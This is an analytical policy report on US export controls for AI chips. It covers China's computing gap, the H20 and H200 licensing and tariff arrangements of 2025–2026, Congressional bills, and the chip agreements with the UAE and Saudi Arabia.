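DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2, a December 2025 model, that the model's general knowledge lagged behind that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. The next month, several Chinese technology leaders publicly lowered expectations of overtaking the United States, citing limited computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). By contrast, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported, but Huawei has an interest in saying so because it sells the chips. Developers also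 have an interest in complaining about shortages, since this may help them obtain state support or looser rules.

Chinese developers increasingly use different suppliers' chips for training models and for running them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated speed, after official Nvidia sales stopped. Cunningham's analysis suggests that the Huawei chips mostly run finished models. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs for answering users' questions, but eight to ten of them for training a leading model.

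In a leaked talk to investors in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of the training. Cunningham finds no evidence that DeepSeek used them for the longest and most demanding stage, in which the model learns from trillions of words of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for that stage.

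The best evidence that Chinese chips can do this work comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers from the small memory Meituan described that these were probably Huawei's older 910Bs or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Outsiders cannot verify Meituan's claim, though Cunningham finds it consistent with what the company disclosed. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, where they can get them, for at least the next few years, because Chinese chip software is buggy and poorly documented.

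### Why the two gaps differ

A developer can reach last year's level of ability with far less computation than the company that got there first. The leaders have shown which approaches work, and others have published ways to save computation. Chinese developers rely heavily on the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model has a great many weights but uses only a small part of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common approximation for the computation needed to train a model is

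operations = 6 × (weights used per token) × (tokens of training text)

LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 10^25 operations. Using all the weights for every token would have made the figure 33 times as high. American companies can use this design too, so it does not close the gap by itself, but it does reduce the computation enough for a developer with few chips to match the abilities of older models.

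Very large training runs sometimes add little ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 to train DeepSeek-V3.2. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. The two models are one point apart on Epoch AI's general index. By these estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much computation to reach about the same level five months earlier. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 scored higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

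Developers who are behind can also learn from the leading models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers or using the stronger model to grade its work. They then benefit from the computing power that went into the stronger model without having to buy the chips. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such activity to Chinese developers. scaling01 is sure that distillation accounts for some of China's progress but doubts that outsiders can say how much. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese companies' scores have risen faster than American companies' scores, which is consistent with both large-scale distillation and a greater focus on the most visible tests. Distillation may also help explain the pattern in the cyber results, as The Decoder has suggested. The public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so other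 developers can learn less about it from them.

Chinese developers also have more computing power than the chip rules allow them to buy. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, smugglers had supplied a third of the computing power in China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that this excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, so China's 10% share understates what its developers can use.

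The most important reason may be that the usual tests measure a single copy of a model, which takes far less computing power than a whole AI business. By Cunningham's estimate, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five. A delay of six weeks hardly shows in a comparison measured in months. But a company that can train ten models in those 49 days can test more ideas, discard the failures and still release on schedule.

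DeepSeek appears to have enough chips to serve its users at present. Cunningham puts its paid traffic at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, which 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle if most requests went to DeepSeek's smaller model. DeepSeek's prices do not suggest a severe shortage either. AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, against $85 on Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but lower prices and poorer customers probably explain part of that gap, so it is weak evidence of a chip shortage.

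Supporters of the controls expect these differences to matter more over time. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues that China's need for computing power is growing exponentially and that its shortage will therefore get worse.

### What a fair test would need

Whether the controls worked depends on what they were supposed to prevent. If the aim was to keep China from having good models, the record of 2026 is poor. If it was to limit how many such models China can train and how widely it can use them, the gap in computing power looks like success, provided the controls caused it. There is too little public evidence to judge the effect on military uses. The House committee cites procurement records of Chinese military bodies adopting DeepSeek's models, but the records do not show whether more chips would have let those bodies do more.

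A test would also have to match each model to the rule in force when its developer got the chips. It would need a reasonable count of smuggled and rented chips to distinguish a rule that was poorly enforced from one that denied developers chips but made no difference to their models. Public data allow rough estimates of these quantities but are not good enough to separate their effects.

A chip shortage would show most directly in the size of China's training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of that almost three years later. The formula above gives a little over 2 × 10^25 for Kimi K3, China's largest known model, if Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. That would be about as much as GPT-4 needed three years earlier, and xAI had already used more than 20 times as much. Smaller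 Chinese training runs are what one would expect if the controls worked, but also if Chinese companies had less money or preferred cheaper methods.

To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know what Chinese companies would have done without the controls. Epoch's comparison of the two countries' models begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it has no earlier period for comparison. The rules also applied to all Chinese developers at once, leaving no unaffected group. European companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely and still fell behind. In the spring of 2025, a model by France's Mistral scored 135 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 139. Access to chips was evidently not enough for Europe, but China has more AI engineers and much larger technology companies, and might have made better use of the same access.

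The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to economise on computation, so the quality of their models is a poorer measure of any shortage. American companies greatly increased their spending on data centres, which would probably have widened the gap in computing power even without the controls. A change in the rules would give researchers a rough before-and-after comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. If Chinese models did not then improve noticeably faster within a year or two, it would show that computing power had not been what held them back.

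## Selling less advanced chips to China: the H20 and the H200, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China. Nine months later it was offering licences for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power. By May 2026 BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 H200-class chips to Chinese companies. Few seem to have reached data centres in mainland China, mostly because Beijing withheld its own approval, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

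### The H20 from April to November 2025

At first, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed one, citing a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and parts orders it could no longer use. AMD also had to get licences for its China chip, the MI308.

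The block lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 controls as a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in its talks with Beijing. These explanations are hard to reconcile with the reason given in April, because a magnet deal does not reduce the risk that the chips will be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

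In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging for licence applications.

The fee raised almost nothing because Beijing did not want Chinese companies to buy the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, on which a 15% fee would come to $7.5 million. By November, Space Daily (2025) reported, Beijing was banning large Chinese companies from buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them, while the White House still would not let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips in China.

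### Why a chip with a low TPP is still useful

The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters most while a model generates its answer, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip must read every weight in use from memory for each token.

Suppose a model uses 70 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in one byte. The chip then has to read 70 gigabytes per token, which the H20 can do about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The arithmetic takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion per token. At 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the H20 could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second. With a single user, memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the H20 is the faster chip.

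Commercial services handle many users at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. By the same arithmetic, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The real figures are lower, because the chip must also read each user's stored conversation from memory. A busy service that answers short questions would get far more from an H100 than from an H20. The H20 compares best with the H100 when conversations and answers are long, as with models that reason before they reply. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more H20s after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

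Unlike the 2023 limits, the April 2025 letter took memory into account. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two.

### The H200 and the trade talks

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. According to JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X, and the US government would take 25% of sales. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, with more and faster memory.

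Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The US had already made technology concessions that year on chip-design software and on affiliates of listed companies.

Using controls this way gives Washington something to offer, but it also encourages Beijing to seek more concessions by restricting its own exports, as it did with rare earths. The H200 was also an odd offer, because Beijing had asked for high-bandwidth memory in the 2025 talks and instead got permission to buy finished American chips that compete with Huawei's.

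### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which keeps companies from designing a new chip to fit the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within the limits for case-by-case review | Within a tariff band |
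|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 55,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped there from a third country, and for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes this as a guard against evasion through intermediary countries. Alibaba, for example, has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore.

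To protect American buyers, the exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers. This is hard to promise when factories are full, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes.

The rule also caps each model's sales to China and Macau, measured in total computing power, at 50% of its sales to US customers since launch. If US customers had bought two million H200s, Nvidia could sell one million to China and Macau. The cap rises as US customers buy more.

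Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of the chips there, checking their TPP, memory and connection speed against the licence application. The test should catch chips that are more powerful than their maker claims, but it does not show who will use them.

BIS relies on the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which must screen the people who use its chips remotely and keep out military users and organisations on the Entity List. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from eight countries, including China and Russia, and describe the data centre's physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips may not share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

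The exporter gets most of this information from its customer. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. These conditions are therefore much harder to enforce than the laboratory test.

### A tariff in place of an export fee

The government collects its 25% through an import tariff, which President Trump imposed on 14 January in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). H200s for China would ordinarily ship straight from Taiwan. But case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so the seller has to bring the chips into the United States first, where customs charges 25% of their value. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of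 duty that importers can often claim on goods they send abroad again.

The tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China, although the proclamation does not single out the country. It exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, and a German buyer can avoid the tariff by having its chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

The tariff applies to chips in two narrow performance bands, set out in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). One band covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The other covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, which includes the MI325X. The tariff would not apply to an H100 sent to China by the same route, because its memory bandwidth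 is too low for either band. Because the tariff is formally a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, though it affects a sale to China in much the same way as an export tax would.

### Would American sales weaken Huawei?

Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software. If Chinese developers move to Huawei's software, they will help find and fix its faults, giving Huawei a better product to sell abroad. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market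 was "a disservice to our country".

Supporters of selling the chips point to Huawei's growth. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials were impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and expected the company to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

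That forecast is several times Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000. The House Select Committee on the CCP replied that the comparison with Nvidia's system ignored total computing power, and that the United States had about 75% of the world's supply. The committee's chairman wrote to Lutnick four days after Trump's announcement.

The approvals would have added substantially to China's supply of computing power. If each approved chip counts as one H100, the 880,000 approved by May equal Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total computing power output in 2026. Their actual computing power is somewhat higher, because the MI325X is about a third stronger than an H100 by TPP. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would have equalled almost four times Huawei's output.

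These sales would deprive Huawei of customers only if it had chips to spare, and at present it does not seem to. The House committee's letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei's orders priority. An unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. When buyers will pay that much, Huawei can sell whatever it makes, and each imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. American sales could still hurt Huawei later by lowering its prices and slowing the move to its software.

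The former congressman compares the chip controls to earlier controls on satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. The chip controls have also created an incentive to design around American suppliers. But foreign satellite makers could fill the orders, whereas Huawei still cannot make enough chips for China alone.

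The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is also weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other buyers. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the order backlog was so large that BIS's new limits on sales to foreign data centres would not reduce total revenue. The claim would become stronger again if demand elsewhere fell.

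### Approved by Washington, held back by Beijing

Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s in January 2026, Mayer Brown reported, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

BIS kept approving sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed the licensing records on 19 November. These are the approvals by buyer, including subsidiaries, from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*:

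| Buyer | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 358,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This casts doubt on the rule's promise to exclude military users, although BIS has its own definition of a military user and the listing does not by itself oblige it to refuse a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that some approved buyers or server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

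None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, according to the records, and an official statement in July still called H200 shipments "minimal". That month The Information reported that Beijing would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run models on Chinese chips. American sellers cannot take Huawei's customers if Beijing decides who may buy, and Beijing was admitting American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

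Shipments then increased. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

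These figures are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. The Hong Kong stock would also account for nearly all the Nvidia chips approved up to May, since at least 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. Nvidia may have shipped chips before booking the revenue, or received more licences after May, or the two sources may have overstated the size of the stock. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors.

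On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason, but Beijing's limits are one likely cause. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that China had already refused most deliveries. Politics in Washington may be another cause. Huang had resigned five days earlier over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied that she did. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump intervened.

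Some Chinese demand has moved to a weaker product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia, however, has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Bills in Congress

Congress tried to restrict these sales before the H200 decision. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the bill's supporters failed to keep it in that year's defence authorisation act. BIS's January rule includes a milder version of this requirement, a certification on US supply.

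Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month. The original bill would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing advanced chips for China and six other countries. Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Mast compared this to the oversight of missile sales. The power would be limited, because a president can veto such a resolution and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one.

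Senator Banks got a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to include it in the final text, along with bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

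The revised act would ban sales to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban would leave the January 2026 rule in place. Unless the final text keeps the 30-day review, a future administration could resume H200 sales without asking Congress.

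## The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted more AI chips than the United States would license. Both have cheap energy and very large state investment funds, and both want to run AI data centres for customers far beyond their borders. The US export rules now have a section for the UAE, which lists organisations that may import advanced AI chips without a licence. The UAE's largest data-centre project is still under construction, and Iran has threatened to attack it.

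### G42 and the removal of Huawei equipment

The UAE's main AI company is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. G42 used Huawei equipment and had other business with Chinese companies, which worried American officials. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company. G42 had already said it was phasing out its Chinese hardware, and its investment fund soon sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

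In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, in a deal that included work on Microsoft's Azure cloud (UA.News, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 thus gave up its Chinese suppliers for access to American technology, and Microsoft gained an inside view of G42's operations. The public evidence that G42's Huawei equipment is gone comes mostly from G42 and from officials who supported the deal.

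### The announcements of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the same week the Commerce Department said it would drop the AI Diffusion Framework. The American and Emirati governments announced a technology partnership and a campus for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States and said a consortium led by G42 would build it.

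Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

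Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created an AI company, Humain, that month. Humain and Nvidia agreed on plans for up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

The number of chips that Stargate UAE's gigawatt can power depends on the chip model. If a GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt is enough for 500,000 of them. Their combined total processing performance would equal that of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all of China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Stargate UAE alone could have roughly 85% as much computing power as China had then.

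### The licences of autumn 2025

The announcements did not authorise any shipments. The UAE was still in country group D:4, so each seller needed a licence from BIS. Reuters had reported in May that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The licences that followed covered far fewer chips.

American companies were the first to receive licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400, which Microsoft would import as GB300s. If Microsoft converted the chips by total processing performance (TPP), those 60,400 A100s are equivalent to only about 5,500 GB300s.

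Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At about 55,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance came to 1.9 billion TPP, or about 122,000 H100s. The Diffusion Framework would have allowed the whole UAE 790 million TPP over three years, and a single approved company up to 1.5825 billion by the end of 2025. Each allowance therefore exceeded both of the old limits, and the new administration had not published any limits of its own. But G42's chips would use only about 70 of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, so the project needed either more licences or chips that its American partners imported themselves.

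### Which security conditions are public

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that some UAE companies have developed compliance systems to meet the US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion that came with earlier approvals. G42 presents its system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as a way to meet US security and export rules wherever the company runs advanced chips. Morgan Lewis expects these arrangements to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region.

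The detailed terms are mostly secret. US law keeps export licences confidential, although the chairmen of certain congressional committees can obtain the records and release them, as happened with the H200 approvals for China. The public therefore cannot tell how often inspectors visit G42's sites, which customers G42 must refuse or what would make it lose the approval.

BIS's July 2026 rule gives no such details either. In it, BIS praises the UAE's export controls and says it keeps an export control officer there. But the rule attaches nothing like the Diffusion Framework's 19 published conditions to the companies it approves, and the column for G42's address reads "[RESERVED]". Secrecy is normal for a single licence, and publishing a site's defences would help attackers. Secrecy is harder to justify for a standing approval, because outsiders cannot compare the terms with those for other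 countries.

### The July 2026 rule

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July. BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS gave military reasons first, citing the UAE's designation as a US Major Defense Partner in 2024 and what it called the country's key role during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

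Moving to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted only the organisations on a new list:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible |
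| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| MGX | Licence needed, with favourable review | Not eligible |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Not eligible unless BIS approves them |

The Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets trusted recipients import certain military and dual-use goods without individual licences. The American companies can use it to bring in security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal cameras.

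A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The buyer and any intermediary can be unlisted, according to an analysis on Mondaq. An unlisted Dubai trading firm could therefore order servers for Microsoft's data centre without a licence, but would need one to order them for its own.

The list sets no maximum number of chips, so G42 could import more than the 35,000 GB300s its 2025 licence covered. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips.

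The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. To keep it after 6 April 2027, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply to BIS. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, registering a new parent company in the United States or selling control to American investors. Only the last would end Sheikh Tahnoun's control of G42. If a new registration were enough, G42 could gain permanent approval without changing who decides how it uses the chips.

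Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require him to consult the Defense Department, which normally takes part in reviewing export licences, so its objections might carry less weight here than in the review of a single shipment.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund for AI investments, is not on the list. BIS says only that it intends to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. It gives no explanation. The statement appears in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, so sellers still have to apply each time.

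### How the November rule restated the requirement

The July rule had an odd legal basis. The law firm Covington explains that BIS based the UAE requirement for the stronger chips, class 3A090.a, on the worldwide licence requirement in the Diffusion Framework. Elsewhere, BIS enforced that requirement only as far as the older rules had gone, for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The UAE was no longer in any of these groups, so BIS in effect revived one part of the framework for one country. For the weaker class, 3A090.b, it wrote the UAE into the regulation by name. The amended text of the exemption for approved companies likewise covered only the weaker class, so sellers of Nvidia's best chips had to rely on the rule's introduction and the list.

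By November BIS was repealing the framework, so it could no longer use it in this way. The new rule brought back the licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster, but the UAE had left D:4 in July. Without a separate provision, unapproved Emirati companies would have needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips only where an end-use or end-user control applied. The November rule therefore names the UAE alongside those groups and keeps an exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

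Approved companies are still subject to the controls on end uses and end users. G42 can import GB300s freely, but under the November rule it would need a licence before providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is equivalent to about 218 of these chips, or about three of Nvidia's racks.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable list. It remains in Country Group D:4, so sellers to Humain still need licences. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states or strategic partners. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Framework. The administration has instead made separate arrangements with each partner, in the Gulf and elsewhere.

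### The case for hosting

Supporters of hosting American AI data centres in the UAE point first to its electricity supply. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), a column in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that projects totalling 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections in the United States, and that new AI campuses can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. One project pairs 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours without sun. It cost $6.1 billion and should start in 2027. A 1-gigawatt gas plant dedicated to data centres is also under construction.

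Running constantly at 5 gigawatts, the full campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what the whole country consumed in 2025. The UAE does not have 5 gigawatts to spare, so its advantage is how quickly it can build new supply. The country does not let companies buy renewable power directly from producers, which is a problem for American firms with clean-energy targets.

Another argument for the agreements is Gulf investment in the United States. MGX was an early investor in Stargate's American data centres, and Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had tied chip licences to matching Emirati investment in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing a share of OpenAI's planned funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. BIS values Emirati direct investment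 in the United States at over $1 trillion, but official US statistics have shown tens of billions, so the larger figure presumably includes other assets or pledges.

Supporters also argue that American chips keep Chinese suppliers out. G42's experience supports this, since the company gave up Huawei as a supplier to work with Microsoft and Nvidia. But Huawei could not have equipped a campus of this size in 2025 or 2026, so Washington benefits mainly in later years, when Huawei may have chips to export.

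### The case against

Critics doubt that G42's break with China is complete or permanent. The UAE trades heavily with China and has reasons to stay on good terms with both powers. BIS describes the country as a global logistics hub where illicit buyers might try to exploit the new status. G42 has a strong incentive to comply because it would lose much if American inspectors found a violation. That incentive would weaken once G42 had the chips it needed, although the company would still depend on American companies for newer chips and repairs.

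The arrangement also gives the UAE influence over Washington. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced partnerships with the state oil company ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi government, and agreed to work with the sovereign fund Mubadala on investment analysis. OpenAI is now a partner in the campus, an approved importer of chips, a supplier to the Emirati state and a possible recipient of Gulf money. If BIS punished G42, it would also hurt OpenAI and Oracle, so both companies would have reason to object. The April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage in return, but only if officials are willing to let the approval lapse while American partners depend on the site.

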